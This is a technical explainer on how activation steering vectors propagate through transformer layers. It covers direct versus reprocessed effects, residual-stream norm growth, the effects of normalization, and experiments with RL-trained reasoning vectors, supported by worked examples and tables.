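# How Steering Vectors Propagate Through a Language Model

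## What happens when a vector is added inside a transformer

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change the text it produces. The model's weights don't change. Adding a vector at just one layer can turn a hostile continuation into an affectionate one, or make a model refuse a harmless request. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers, one after another, so a vector added partway up the stack must still pass through many layers before it affects the model's choice of words.

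Early methods ran a separate gradient descent search to find each such vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that subtracting one set of activations from another is enough. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. When the prompt was "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love. The researchers compare the vectors to "virtual bias terms", where a bias is a constant that a network adds whatever its input.

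One pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and later work therefore averages over many examples. The mean difference is the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, compute theirs from 500 generated texts on each side. They write the intervention as

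h ← h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector.

### The residual stream and its blocks

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and refines that vector through a stack of blocks. *PatchLens* (2026) defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position, and the residual stream as the activations at one position across the layers. In GPT-2-XL, which Turner used in several experiments, each activation has 1,600 entries.

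*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no computing itself; each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. Anything a layer or a researcher adds to the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer removes it.

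A block contains two layers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write its update in two steps:

m = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = m + MLP(Norm(m))

In words: normalize, apply attention, add; normalize, apply the MLP, add.

Normalization keeps the inputs of each layer in a steady range. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both act on the copy that a layer reads and leave the stream unchanged. The added vector therefore keeps its full length in the stream, but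 each later layer receives it at a scale set by the length of everything else in the stream. As a result, the same α can have a different effective strength at different depths.

An attention layer moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention scores, and the query and key matrices that produce them form the QK circuit. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The value and output matrices form the value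 path, or OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the scores, which determine the positions a head draws on, are separable from the value path, which determines what content it moves. A steering vector can change queries and keys and so redirect attention, or it can travel through the value path while attention stays the same.

The MLP handles each position separately. Its first matrix produces one number per neuron, a nonlinear function transforms each number, and a second matrix converts the results back into a vector for the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector and its output weights as the vector that the neuron adds in proportion to its activity. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A small α may therefore leave a neuron at zero where a larger α activates it, and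 doubling α need not double the response.

After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### The direct and the reprocessed effect

Because every block only adds to the stream, the path of a steering vector has a simple algebraic form. Let h be the stream at the layer where the vector will enter, and let n blocks follow. In an ordinary run the first of these blocks adds an update u₁ (its attention output plus its MLP output), the next adds u₂, and so on, so that the stream ends as

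h + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Now add αv to h. The first block receives h + αv and its update changes to u₁(α). The second receives h + αv + u₁(α) and adds u₂(α). Carrying this on to the last block gives

final state = h + αv + R(α), with R(α) = u₁(α) + u₂(α) + … + uₙ(α)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this expression by unrolling the blocks in the same way. In a full model, h, v and R each have one row per token position, and attention lets a vector added at one position change the updates at later positions.

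The term R(α) invites a misreading. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as the effect of steering that αv does not capture, yet their formula sums the complete updates of the later blocks, and those blocks write a great deal when nobody is steering anything. With α at zero, R(0) is just the ordinary updates. To isolate what the vector caused, subtract the ordinary run from the steered one:

change in final state = αv + (R(α) − R(0))

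The first term produces the direct effect, the part of the vector's influence that reaches the unembedding through the residual stream without being transformed by later layers. The term in parentheses produces the reprocessed effect, which comes from later layers changing their outputs in response to the vector. The final normalization makes it harder to separate these effects on the logits because its divisor depends on both terms. By convention, the direct effect is the change in logits from the ordinary run when the later updates are held at R(0), and the reprocessed effect is the rest of the total change.

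The term αv stays the same size even when a later layer erases the vector. The erasure appears as a contribution of −αv to R(α) − R(0), which cancels αv in the sum. A vector with a large direct effect can therefore have a small total effect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in ordinary models of components that erase information this way. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may delete what they read.

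A vector's effect also depends on where it is added. Sinii and colleagues note that a vector added after the last block acts only through the unembedding, so its effect is entirely direct. If the vector is added earlier, each later block can increase the part of its effect that comes from reprocessing.

### A worked example

In a toy model, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the residual stream has two entries. There is no attention or normalization, and the unembedding uses the first entry as the logit of A and the second as the logit of B. After the vector is added, the stream passes through one layer, an MLP with a single ReLU neuron. The neuron subtracts 1 from the first entry, applies the ReLU, and adds twice the result to the second entry.

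Suppose the stream is (2, 1) without steering. The neuron's activity is 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds (0, 2) to the stream. The final state is (2, 3), so token B leads by 1.

The steering vector v = (1, 0) points toward A. With α = 2, the stream becomes (4, 1). The neuron reads the first entry, which is now 4, so its activity rises to 3, it adds (0, 6), and the final state is (4, 7). If the neuron's output had stayed at its ordinary value of (0, 2), the final state would have been (4, 3) and A would have led by 1.

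| Run | Stream after addition | Neuron adds | Final state (A, B) | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 3) | B by 1 |
| α = 2, neuron held at its ordinary output | (4, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) | A by 1 |
| α = 2, neuron free to respond | (4, 1) | (0, 6) | (4, 7) | B by 3 |
| α = −2, neuron free to respond | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | B by 1 |

Here R(0) is (0, 2) and R(2) is (0, 6). The direct effect adds 2 to the logit of A and the reprocessed effect adds 4 to the logit of B, so steering toward A makes B more likely. The probability of A is 27% without steering, 73% with the direct effect alone, and 5% with both effects.

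The last row shows the effect of subtracting the vector. The direct effect lowers A by 2, and the neuron drops to zero, which lowers B by 2, so the gap between the tokens doesn't change. In this small network, the two tokens tie at α = −1 and B leads at every other value, so no steering strength makes A win. The weights were chosen to produce this result. In a trained model, the reprocessed effect could just as well reinforce the direct one, and only measurement can show which happens.

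### Reading activations and testing them

*PatchLens* divides the tools for such measurements into observational tools, which read the internal state without changing it, and interventional tools, which change an activation and record the effect on the output.

The logit lens is an observational method that applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applied to an activation, it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all remaining layers. Applied to a steering vector, it indicates which tokens the vector's direct effect favors but misses its indirect effects through later layers, so in the example above it would return A. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, treats the lens as an approximation that assumes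 directions keep the same meaning from the layer in question to the last. The approximation is reasonable in late layers and gets worse in earlier ones.

A linear probe is a direction whose dot product with an activation predicts whether a concept is present. Researchers fit it on labelled examples, such as activations from positive and negative sentences, and check its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy shows that the activation correlates with the label, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model uses the information to make its prediction. The same caution applies to a mean difference until someone adds it to the residual stream and checks the output.

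Activation patching tests causation by running the model twice, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring how much the output changes. The two runs ordinarily have different prompts, but for steering they can share a prompt and differ only in the added vector. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use this method to freeze parts of a model. To freeze the attention scores, they run the model without steering and store the scores, then run it with steering while substituting the stored scores at every layer. They pick the next token and repeat the procedure for each token after that. If steering still changes the behavior as before, its effect did not depend on changing the attention scores. The second row of the table above shows the same kind of experiment with one neuron.

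Freezing has a weakness too, because it puts the network into a partly steered state that no ordinary run would produce. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, in which case the measured loss understates what the frozen part normally contributes.

### Why steering works, and why it sometimes does not

When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions at the best layer contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. The model's predictions on unrelated text stayed about as good as before. Garbled output would have been unsurprising, because the later layers were trained only on streams that came from text, and a stream with the same vector v added at successive positions may not correspond to any text.

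Part of the explanation must be that v is a difference between activations that the model itself produces, and the later layers have learned to respond to such differences. Many researchers also suppose that models encode concepts as directions, so that a longer step along a direction amounts to more of the concept. This linear representation hypothesis is about activations at one layer, so it does not specify what the updates u₁(α) to uₙ(α) will do.

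Two accounts fit the wedding result. The later layers might operate almost as they would without the vector, supplying grammar and context through R(0), while αv raises the logits of a few relevant words. Or they might process the vector much as they process a prompt about weddings, in which case most of the effect comes from R(α) − R(0). The wedding vector worked at the first layer, worked best at the sixth, and weakened after that. Since αv reaches the final state unchanged from any layer, this dependence on depth seems to favor the second account. The comparison is confounded, though, because the vector comes from the activations of the layer where it is added, and normalization scales it differently at each depth.

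Steering does not always work. In Turner's tests on a range of topics, it made the completions more relevant for every topic except art. Too small an α has no visible effect, and too large an α ruins the text. The decomposition allows several explanations for these failures. Later layers may cancel the vector, a nonlinearity may reverse it, or the sum h + αv may fall outside the range in which those layers work properly. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the field still lacks a mechanistic understanding of how steering vectors work.

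Several kinds of evidence help distinguish these causes. Measuring the stream's length at each depth shows how much influence a fixed vector keeps after normalization. Vectors trained for the last two layers pass through so little of the network that researchers can check each route separately. Experiments on refusal that freeze parts of the computation allow the same check for vectors added in the middle of a model, where most steering takes place. Averaged Jacobians, matrices that relate a very small change at one layer to the resulting change at a later one, identify directions that influence the output across many contexts. Making small changes of varying size to GPT-2's activations tests how much the later layers absorb. In self-repair experiments, researchers remove a component or add a vector, then look for later components that offset the change. Very large values of α test what happens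 when the vector overwhelms the prompt. Activations for the days of the week lie along a curve, so researchers can use them to test what happens when adding a vector moves an activation off that curve in a straight line. A sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, can divide a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) into parts that researchers then test one by one. Finally, a probe can reliably detect some concepts that a vector fails to steer, which helps separate what an activation contains from what the later layers use.

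## How depth, norm growth and normalization change a vector's strength

Each layer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream h as input, so adding the same αv changes that input less where the stream's norm ‖h‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is larger. How much less depends on how fast the norm grows from layer to layer.

### How fast the stream grows

In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) plotted the residual stream's norm at every layer for a range of models. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which made it almost five times as large over those 36 layers. It also grew exponentially over long stretches of most of the other models. It grew even faster in two very small models, but fell in some EleutherAI models.

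Later measurements also show the norm growing across layers, but by different amounts. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Over the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. A fixed vector added at the last of those layers instead of the first would therefore be about three quarters smaller relative to the residual stream in the first two models, and a third smaller in Gemma. Growth also seems to be greater in deeper models. In the controlled experiments of *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), which held width constant, the variance of the last layer's activations rose as the models got deeper.

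The first token in the prompt often breaks the pattern. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, this token's norm has a 310-fold peak as early as layer 2. A vector of ordinary length added at that position would hardly change the next layer's input.

### Why it grows

Adding each layer's output to the stream accounts for some of the growth. If every layer added a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the squared lengths would add up and the norm after L layers would be about √L. Between layers 5 and 41 that gives a factor of 2.9, well short of the growth in GPT-2-XL. The updates must therefore get longer with depth, point partly along the existing stream, or both. Alignment matters a good deal, because an update at right angles to the stream needs 30% of the stream's length to lengthen it by 4.5%, while an update pointing exactly along the stream needs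 only 4.5%. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated updates of the observed size would produce much too little growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes some alignment as natural, since each layer computes its output from the stream.

In GPT-2-XL, the attention and MLP updates both grow at roughly the same rate as the residual stream. Much of this growth appears to come from the weights. The value-path matrices grow at about the same rate, and when the two researchers fed random normalized inputs to the MLPs, the outputs still grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43. The test is imperfect, because random inputs produced much larger outputs than real activations do.

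Why training would produce such weights is less clear. Heimersheim and Turner's favored guess is that writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier for a layer than deleting the old. To delete a vector that an earlier layer wrote, a layer must write its exact negative, but it reads only the normalized stream and so has no direct access to the vector's true scale. If every layer writes slightly larger content instead, the norm grows exponentially. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues similarly that to overwrite a sum of L independent contributions of length 1, the next layer needs an output of length about √L.

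Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, works against this growth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the attention and MLP outputs grow more slowly than the stream, so later layers change the stream proportionally less. However, weight decay does not rule out exponential growth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a bound on the final activations of a transformer trained with weight decay, but that bound grows exponentially with depth. Developers also often exempt the normalization layers' learned scales from the penalty, so it does not restrain their growth.

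### What RMSNorm does to a small change

Leaving the learned scales aside for a moment, RMSNorm maps an activation h with d entries to

N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Every output has length √d, and only the direction of h survives. Now add a small change δ. Write ĥ for h/‖h‖, the activation's direction. To first order the new norm is ‖h‖ + ĥ·δ, because only the part of δ that lies along h makes it longer. Substituting this into N(h + δ) and dropping terms in δ² gives

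N(h + δ) − N(h) ≈ (√d / ‖h‖) · (δ − (ĥ·δ)ĥ)

The matrix that takes δ to this result is the Jacobian of RMSNorm:

J = (√d / ‖h‖) · (I − ĥĥᵀ)

The factor in front divides the change by the current norm. The factor in parentheses removes the component along the activation, since stretching h does not change its direction. The learned scales then multiply each entry by a fixed number. *Transforming Rank* (2026) notes that LayerNorm does the same after removing the mean. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves the formula and shows that its error grows with the square of ‖δ‖/‖h‖, so the formula is accurate when the change is small compared with the activation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that if earlier layers have doubled the norm, the next normalization halves any perturbation it receives.

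Larger changes are easier to understand as angles. Adding a vector at right angles to the activation rotates the activation by arctan(vector length / activation length). The table shows the effect of a vector of length 10 in a model with 1,600 entries per activation, where a normalized input has length √1600 = 40. The fourth column uses the Jacobian.

| Activation length | Vector length ÷ activation length | Turn | Change in the normalized input | Vector length needed for an 11.3° turn |
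|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 11.3° | 8.0 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.04 | 2.3° | 1.6 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.8 | 100 |

The change from the first row to the second roughly matches the growth in GPT-2-XL's residual stream norm between layers 5 and 41. If someone finds a good α at layer 5 and reuses it at layer 41 with a vector of the same length, the intervention is about a fifth as strong relative to the residual stream.

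Real steering vectors are seldom exactly at right angles to the activation, so adding and subtracting the same vector usually turn the activation by different angles. Suppose a vector of length 10 is at 45° to an activation of length 50. Adding the vector also lengthens the activation, so the activation turns by only 7.1°. Subtracting the vector shortens the activation and turns it by 9.4°. As α grows without limit, the normalized activation approaches the direction of v, whatever the prompt.

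### Early vectors and the final normalization

Suppose the vector of length 10 is added where the stream has length 50, and the stream grows to length 500 by the end. The next block receives an activation turned by 11.3°. If no later layer responded to the vector, it would still have length 10 in the final state, which the last normalization divides by about 500. The unembedding would then receive an activation turned by 1.1°.

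That second number depends on the vector's length and the activation's norm at the end of the model, not on the layer where the vector is added. In practice, vectors from early layers also tend to be short, because the mean difference between short activations is usually short.

An early vector therefore has little influence on the output unless later layers add more of the same direction or turn it into other directions to which the unembedding is more sensitive. Later layers would have to write another 90 units along the vector to keep it at 20% of the stream's length in this example. The wedding vector, which worked even from the first layer of GPT-2-XL, was probably amplified or converted in this way. The same divisor has the opposite effect when a researcher removes a component. The norm falls, so normalization scales up everything left in the stream, which is one source of self-repair.

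### Relative strength

Several papers from 2026 avoid the problem of units by stating the dose as a fraction of the activation. Relative strength, written c here, is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. To hold it fixed, a researcher scales a vector v̂ of length 1 by the activation's own norm:

h ← h + c‖h‖v̂

If v̂ is at right angles to the activation, steering now turns the activation by the same angle at every depth: 5.7° for c = 0.1, 26.6° for c = 0.5 and 45° for c = 1. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) apply this rule token by token in three models and sweep c from 0 to 1. They chose it because a single fixed α would be a negligible edit in one model or layer and an overwhelming one in another.

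Raw units can make comparisons across model sizes misleading, because the same coefficient can steer different models at different relative strengths. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models toward concepts such as Paris, using a raw mean difference, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer. The effect grew steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one. This trend doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the length of the raw vector relative to the activation varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across those models, with no clean relation to size.

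When Wu and colleagues used relative strength and chose the layer and c on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer significant. The effect, measured as a gain in the log-probability of the target concept over a control, changed by +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, which still allows a moderate rise. The trend was also not significant when they kept the raw units and the fixed layer but used the stricter measure and a larger set of concepts, so the units were not the only cause of the original trend.

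Setting a vector's strength relative to the stream's length equalizes its share of the next layer's input across layers, but not its share of the final stream that reaches the unembedding. At c = 0.2, a vector added where the stream has length 50 has length 10, which is 2% of a final stream of length 500. Added where the stream has length 250, it has length 50, or 10% of the final stream. Wu and colleagues found that even in relative units, steering worked better with depth and peaked in late layers. Every Qwen3 model in the main analysis did best at about 80% of its depth. Either dilution of the early vectors or clearer concept directions in the late layers would produce this pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

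The dose can also vary from token to token within one layer, though the variation is often small for the last token of the prompt. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of the activation norm at that token was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in four models. In a wider survey, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured 6% to 9% in Llama and Qwen models at three quarters of their depth, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Over all prompt tokens, the figure was about 100% or more in every model, largely because the first few positions have unusual norms. A fixed α therefore gives a fairly even dose at the last prompt token in a Llama model, but a very uneven one in Gemma or across a whole prompt.

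### Rotation, and whether restoring the norm helps

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) propose steering by rotating the activation without changing its length. The rotation stays within a fixed plane, and the researcher chooses an angle instead of the coefficient α. They argue that coefficients are brittle because norms grow across layers, and that direction carries the information because RMSNorm discards length. They also observe that adding a vector just before a normalization already amounts to a rotation of less than 180°. In their experiments on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotation moved models smoothly between refusing and complying.

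The Jacobian supports most of this, but it gives less support to the further idea that a steered activation should keep its original norm. Restoring the norm doesn't change the next layer's input, because the next normalization discards the norm, so any benefit would have to come later in the model.

Aparin and Gaintseva set out to separate the two components. In seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they added a mean difference, computed from 256 pairs of examples, at 75% of the depth. They tested truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (from two datasets). They measured task success and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

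Linear probes confirmed that an activation's direction, rather than its norm, encodes these concepts. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe was 92.5% accurate on full activations and 92.4% accurate on activations scaled to length 1. A probe given only the norm was 53.4% accurate, close to chance.

They then compared plain addition with addition followed by rescaling to the original norm. Both methods give the activation the same direction and differ only in its length. Task success and perplexity were almost identical, and restoring the norm did not reliably improve stability. The researchers also compared adding and rescaling with rotating every token's activation by the same angle. Both of these methods preserve the norm exactly, and the researchers had matched their average alignment with the concept, but the fixed rotation raised perplexity far more at high strengths. Addition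 turns short activations more than long ones and aligned activations less than unaligned ones, whereas the fixed rotation turns them all equally. The way the rotation is distributed across tokens evidently matters more than whether the norm is preserved.

The most direct test of the norm fixed the alignment γ, the cosine between the steered activation and the concept direction, separately for every token, then multiplied the steered activation's norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table below gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's. Its two middle columns follow from the geometry for an activation that starts at right angles to the concept direction.

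| Alignment γ | Relative strength needed | Norm after plain addition | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm raised 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | ×1.01 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | ×1.05 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | ×1.15 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | ×1.40 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, the longer activation had the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs, so strictly preserving the norm was harmful. But its perplexity was still 83 times the normal value, which means the text was ruined. Steering at γ = 0.3 already improved task scores by about 6 percentage points, close to the best result at any strength. The norm made almost no difference at that strength, so it matters mainly when steering is already too strong.

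Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. But scaling an activation enlarges the concept and everything else in equal proportion, and the next layer's normalization undoes the scaling. It seems more likely that scaling helps by giving later layers' updates less weight. If h is multiplied by β, the next layer's output u stays the same while the stream becomes βh + u instead of h + u, so u makes up a smaller share of the stream. At high doses, later layers compute their updates from inputs far outside their usual range, so giving those updates less weight could well improve the text. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also covers only one depth per model, and the six methods it compared did not include Vu and Nguyen's own.

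Xenos and colleagues tested Angular Steering as a baseline, and it performed poorly. They scored how strongly a text expressed a target emotion from 0 to 100, counting only settings that kept the text fluent and on task. Rotation scored 18.1, 22.3 and 27.2 in their three models, compared with 16.5, 19.7 and 23.2 without steering and 58.6, 61.9 and 78.9 for adding a mean difference. These results deserve some caution because the paper proposes a competing method, and rotation may suit refusal better than emotion. Still, choosing an angle instead of a coefficient solves the problem of units but does not guarantee a better intervention.

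### A normalization step that limits a trained vector

In all of these methods, the researcher chooses the vector's strength. Sinii and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to set both the length and the direction of vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector at a time at the output of each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. Without a vector, the model scored 14.3% with the same sampling settings. A vector at layer 22 raised this to 35.5% and one at layer 25 to 38.2%, but the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 20.9% and 21.1%.

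To find the cause, they trained new vectors at successive points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they added the vector just after layer 25's input normalization, so passing through that normalization had limited the vector.

Division by a large norm is unlikely to be the whole reason, because training could have made the vector longer. Vectors from layer 22 and below also pass through the same normalization and do well, perhaps because the layers in between have already changed them into a form that passes through more easily. The learned scales of that normalization might be small in the entries that matter for a vector from layer 24, but Sinii and colleagues did not trace the problem further. The gap is smaller when the model always outputs its most likely token, with scores of 31.4% and 33.4% at layers 23 and 24, compared with 37.1%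 and 40.8% at layers 22 and 25. Llama3.1-8B-It, the other model in the study, has no dip at these layers, so the bottleneck is probably specific to one model's weights.

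## Reasoning vectors in the last two layers

A vector added at one of the last two layers has few routes to the output. Sinii and colleagues tested these routes one by one with the vectors they had trained for mathematical reasoning. In this same set, a normalization step limited the vectors at layers 23 and 24.

### Training one vector at a time

The work continued an earlier project by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, which trained vectors at every layer at once. With these vectors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 87.2% of a set of grade-school word problems, the same share as after reinforcement learning on all its weights. The logit lens linked the vector at layer 2 to programming vocabulary and the one at layer 30 to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The layer 2 result is less reliable because the lens is less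 accurate in early layers.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* instead trains each layer's vector on its own, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers, numbered 0 to 27) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31). During training, the model generates solutions to problems from DeepScaleR, a set of math problems, with the vector added at every token position. A program checks each final answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the vector to make correct solutions more likely.

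The six benchmarks are AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which are American school competitions; MATH500, which has 500 competition problems; MinervaMath, which has university-level science questions; and OlympiadBench, which has olympiad problems. In Qwen, the best single vectors were all in middle layers and raised accuracy from 14.3% to about 40%, while vectors at all layers together raised it to 42.9%. In Llama, the best single vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to about 25%.

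This evidence is limited to two models and one kind of task. Reinforcement learning also favors any mechanism that increases the reward, so a mean-difference vector added at the same layer may work through different parts of the network than a vector trained with reinforcement learning.

### The last layer and the word "To"

In Qwen, the vector at layer 27, which has only a direct effect, closed about half of the gap between the unsteered model and the model with vectors at all layers. Its cosine with the row for "To" in the unembedding matrix was 0.37, and no other token's row exceeded 0.16. Across 256 prompts, the vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mainly at the first token of the answer.

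The vector is the same at every position, but because of the softmax, it has a large effect only where the model was already close to choosing the token it promotes. Suppose it raises the logit of "To" by 3 and leaves all other logits unchanged. If "To" had a probability of 20%, it now has 83%. If it had a probability of 0.001%, as it might in the middle of an equation, it now has only 0.02%.

Sinii and colleagues therefore removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt, so the model continued from that word. For Llama they used "Step", the token that its last-layer vector promotes most at the start of an answer.

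| Model and decoding | No vector | Opening word only | Last-layer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sampling | 14.3% | 25.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen, most likely token | 24.8% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| Llama, sampling | 11.7% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| Llama, most likely token | 21.5% | 22.4% | 21.6% |

In Qwen, the single word "To" recovered 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. The vector's direct effect within one forward pass is simple, but it can change the whole solution because the model computes every later token from text that begins with "To".

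The vector does much less in Llama. No token clearly aligns with it best, with cosines of 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step". When the model always picks the most likely token, the opening word even does slightly better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps because it stays active after the first token, but a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence for this.

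Experiments on other models support the idea that a fixed vector is too rigid near the output. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning. A fixed vector worked well in lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, even though the gradients that trained it were about as large there as in the early layers. The researchers then kept the vector's direction fixed but let its strength depend on each token's activation. This improved results at all four late layers they tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not produce the same gain. The learned strengths in late layers clustered near 0 and 1, so the vector was mostly off or fully on. A vector added earlier may not need to vary in strength, because the layers after it can respond differently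 to different tokens.

### One block earlier

The vector at Qwen's layer 26 raised accuracy to about 38%, compared with about 30% for the one at layer 27. Only the last block processes the layer 26 vector, so Sinii and colleagues inserted the same trained vector at different points in that block.

Inserting the vector after the whole block isolates its direct effect. Accuracy was lower than with the vector in its usual place, but still higher than without it. When the vector is inserted between attention and the MLP, the MLP receives it but attention does not. This retained over half of the vector's gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so the MLP is an important part of the mechanism in both models. The rest of the gain depends on attention receiving the vector.

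To find where attention contributes to the vector's effect, they added the vector to the input of one query, key or value projection at a time. The 28 heads in Qwen's last block each have their own query matrix but share four key matrices and four value matrices, so seven heads use each value matrix.

| Test in the last block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Vector after the whole block (direct effect only) | Still helps, but less than in its usual place | Close to the last-layer vector |
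| Vector after attention (MLP can respond) | Over half of the gain | About 70% of the gain |
| Vector in a single query or key projection | Little effect | Near the after-attention result |
| Vector in a single value projection | One of the four reaches the full result | None of the eight does |
| New vector trained after attention | 38.8%, matching the original | 19.9%, matching the original |

The result for the value projection suggests that attention in Qwen contributes by moving different content rather than by drawing on different positions. Testing projections one at a time could still miss a change in attention scores that needs several heads at once. In Llama, the group also steered either one whole head or all heads but one, and no single head accounted for the missing gain. Several heads seem to contribute together, but the group did not determine how.

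The last row of the table shows that a vector can produce the full gain without attention ever receiving it. But this is a new vector, and the original lost accuracy when it skipped attention. Sinii and colleagues accept that the Llama result could mean either that the original vector effectively bypasses attention or that training found an equally good solution that uses only the MLP.

The researchers also looked at individual tokens in a few Qwen solutions, with the vector added after attention. Besides promoting "To" at the start of paragraphs, the vector promoted "calculations" over "solution", as well as line breaks and the marks that open comments in Python code. The researchers guess that avoiding "solution" makes the model less likely to finish too early.

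### Why a head's value path adds a constant

One line of algebra explains how the value path can transmit a vector without any change in attention. Let xⱼ be the normalized input at position j and aⱼ the score the head gives that position. With value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, the head writes

W_O Σⱼ aⱼ W_V xⱼ

Now add the same vector s to xⱼ at every position, for the values only:

W_O Σⱼ aⱼ W_V (xⱼ + s) = W_O Σⱼ aⱼ W_V xⱼ + (Σⱼ aⱼ) W_O W_V s

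The scores sum to one, so the last term is W_O W_V s whatever the scores are. For instance, suppose two positions have values 4 and 10. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, their weighted average is 5.8, and with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, it is 9.4. Adding 2 to both values raises each average by 2, to 7.8 and 11.4.

A vector added after attention can absorb this constant if it equals s plus the sum of W_O W_V s over all the heads. This is one way the newly trained vectors could have matched the originals. The formula holds only if s is added at every position. If a researcher steers only the generated tokens, each head adds W_O W_V s multiplied by its total score on those tokens, which changes from one token to the next.

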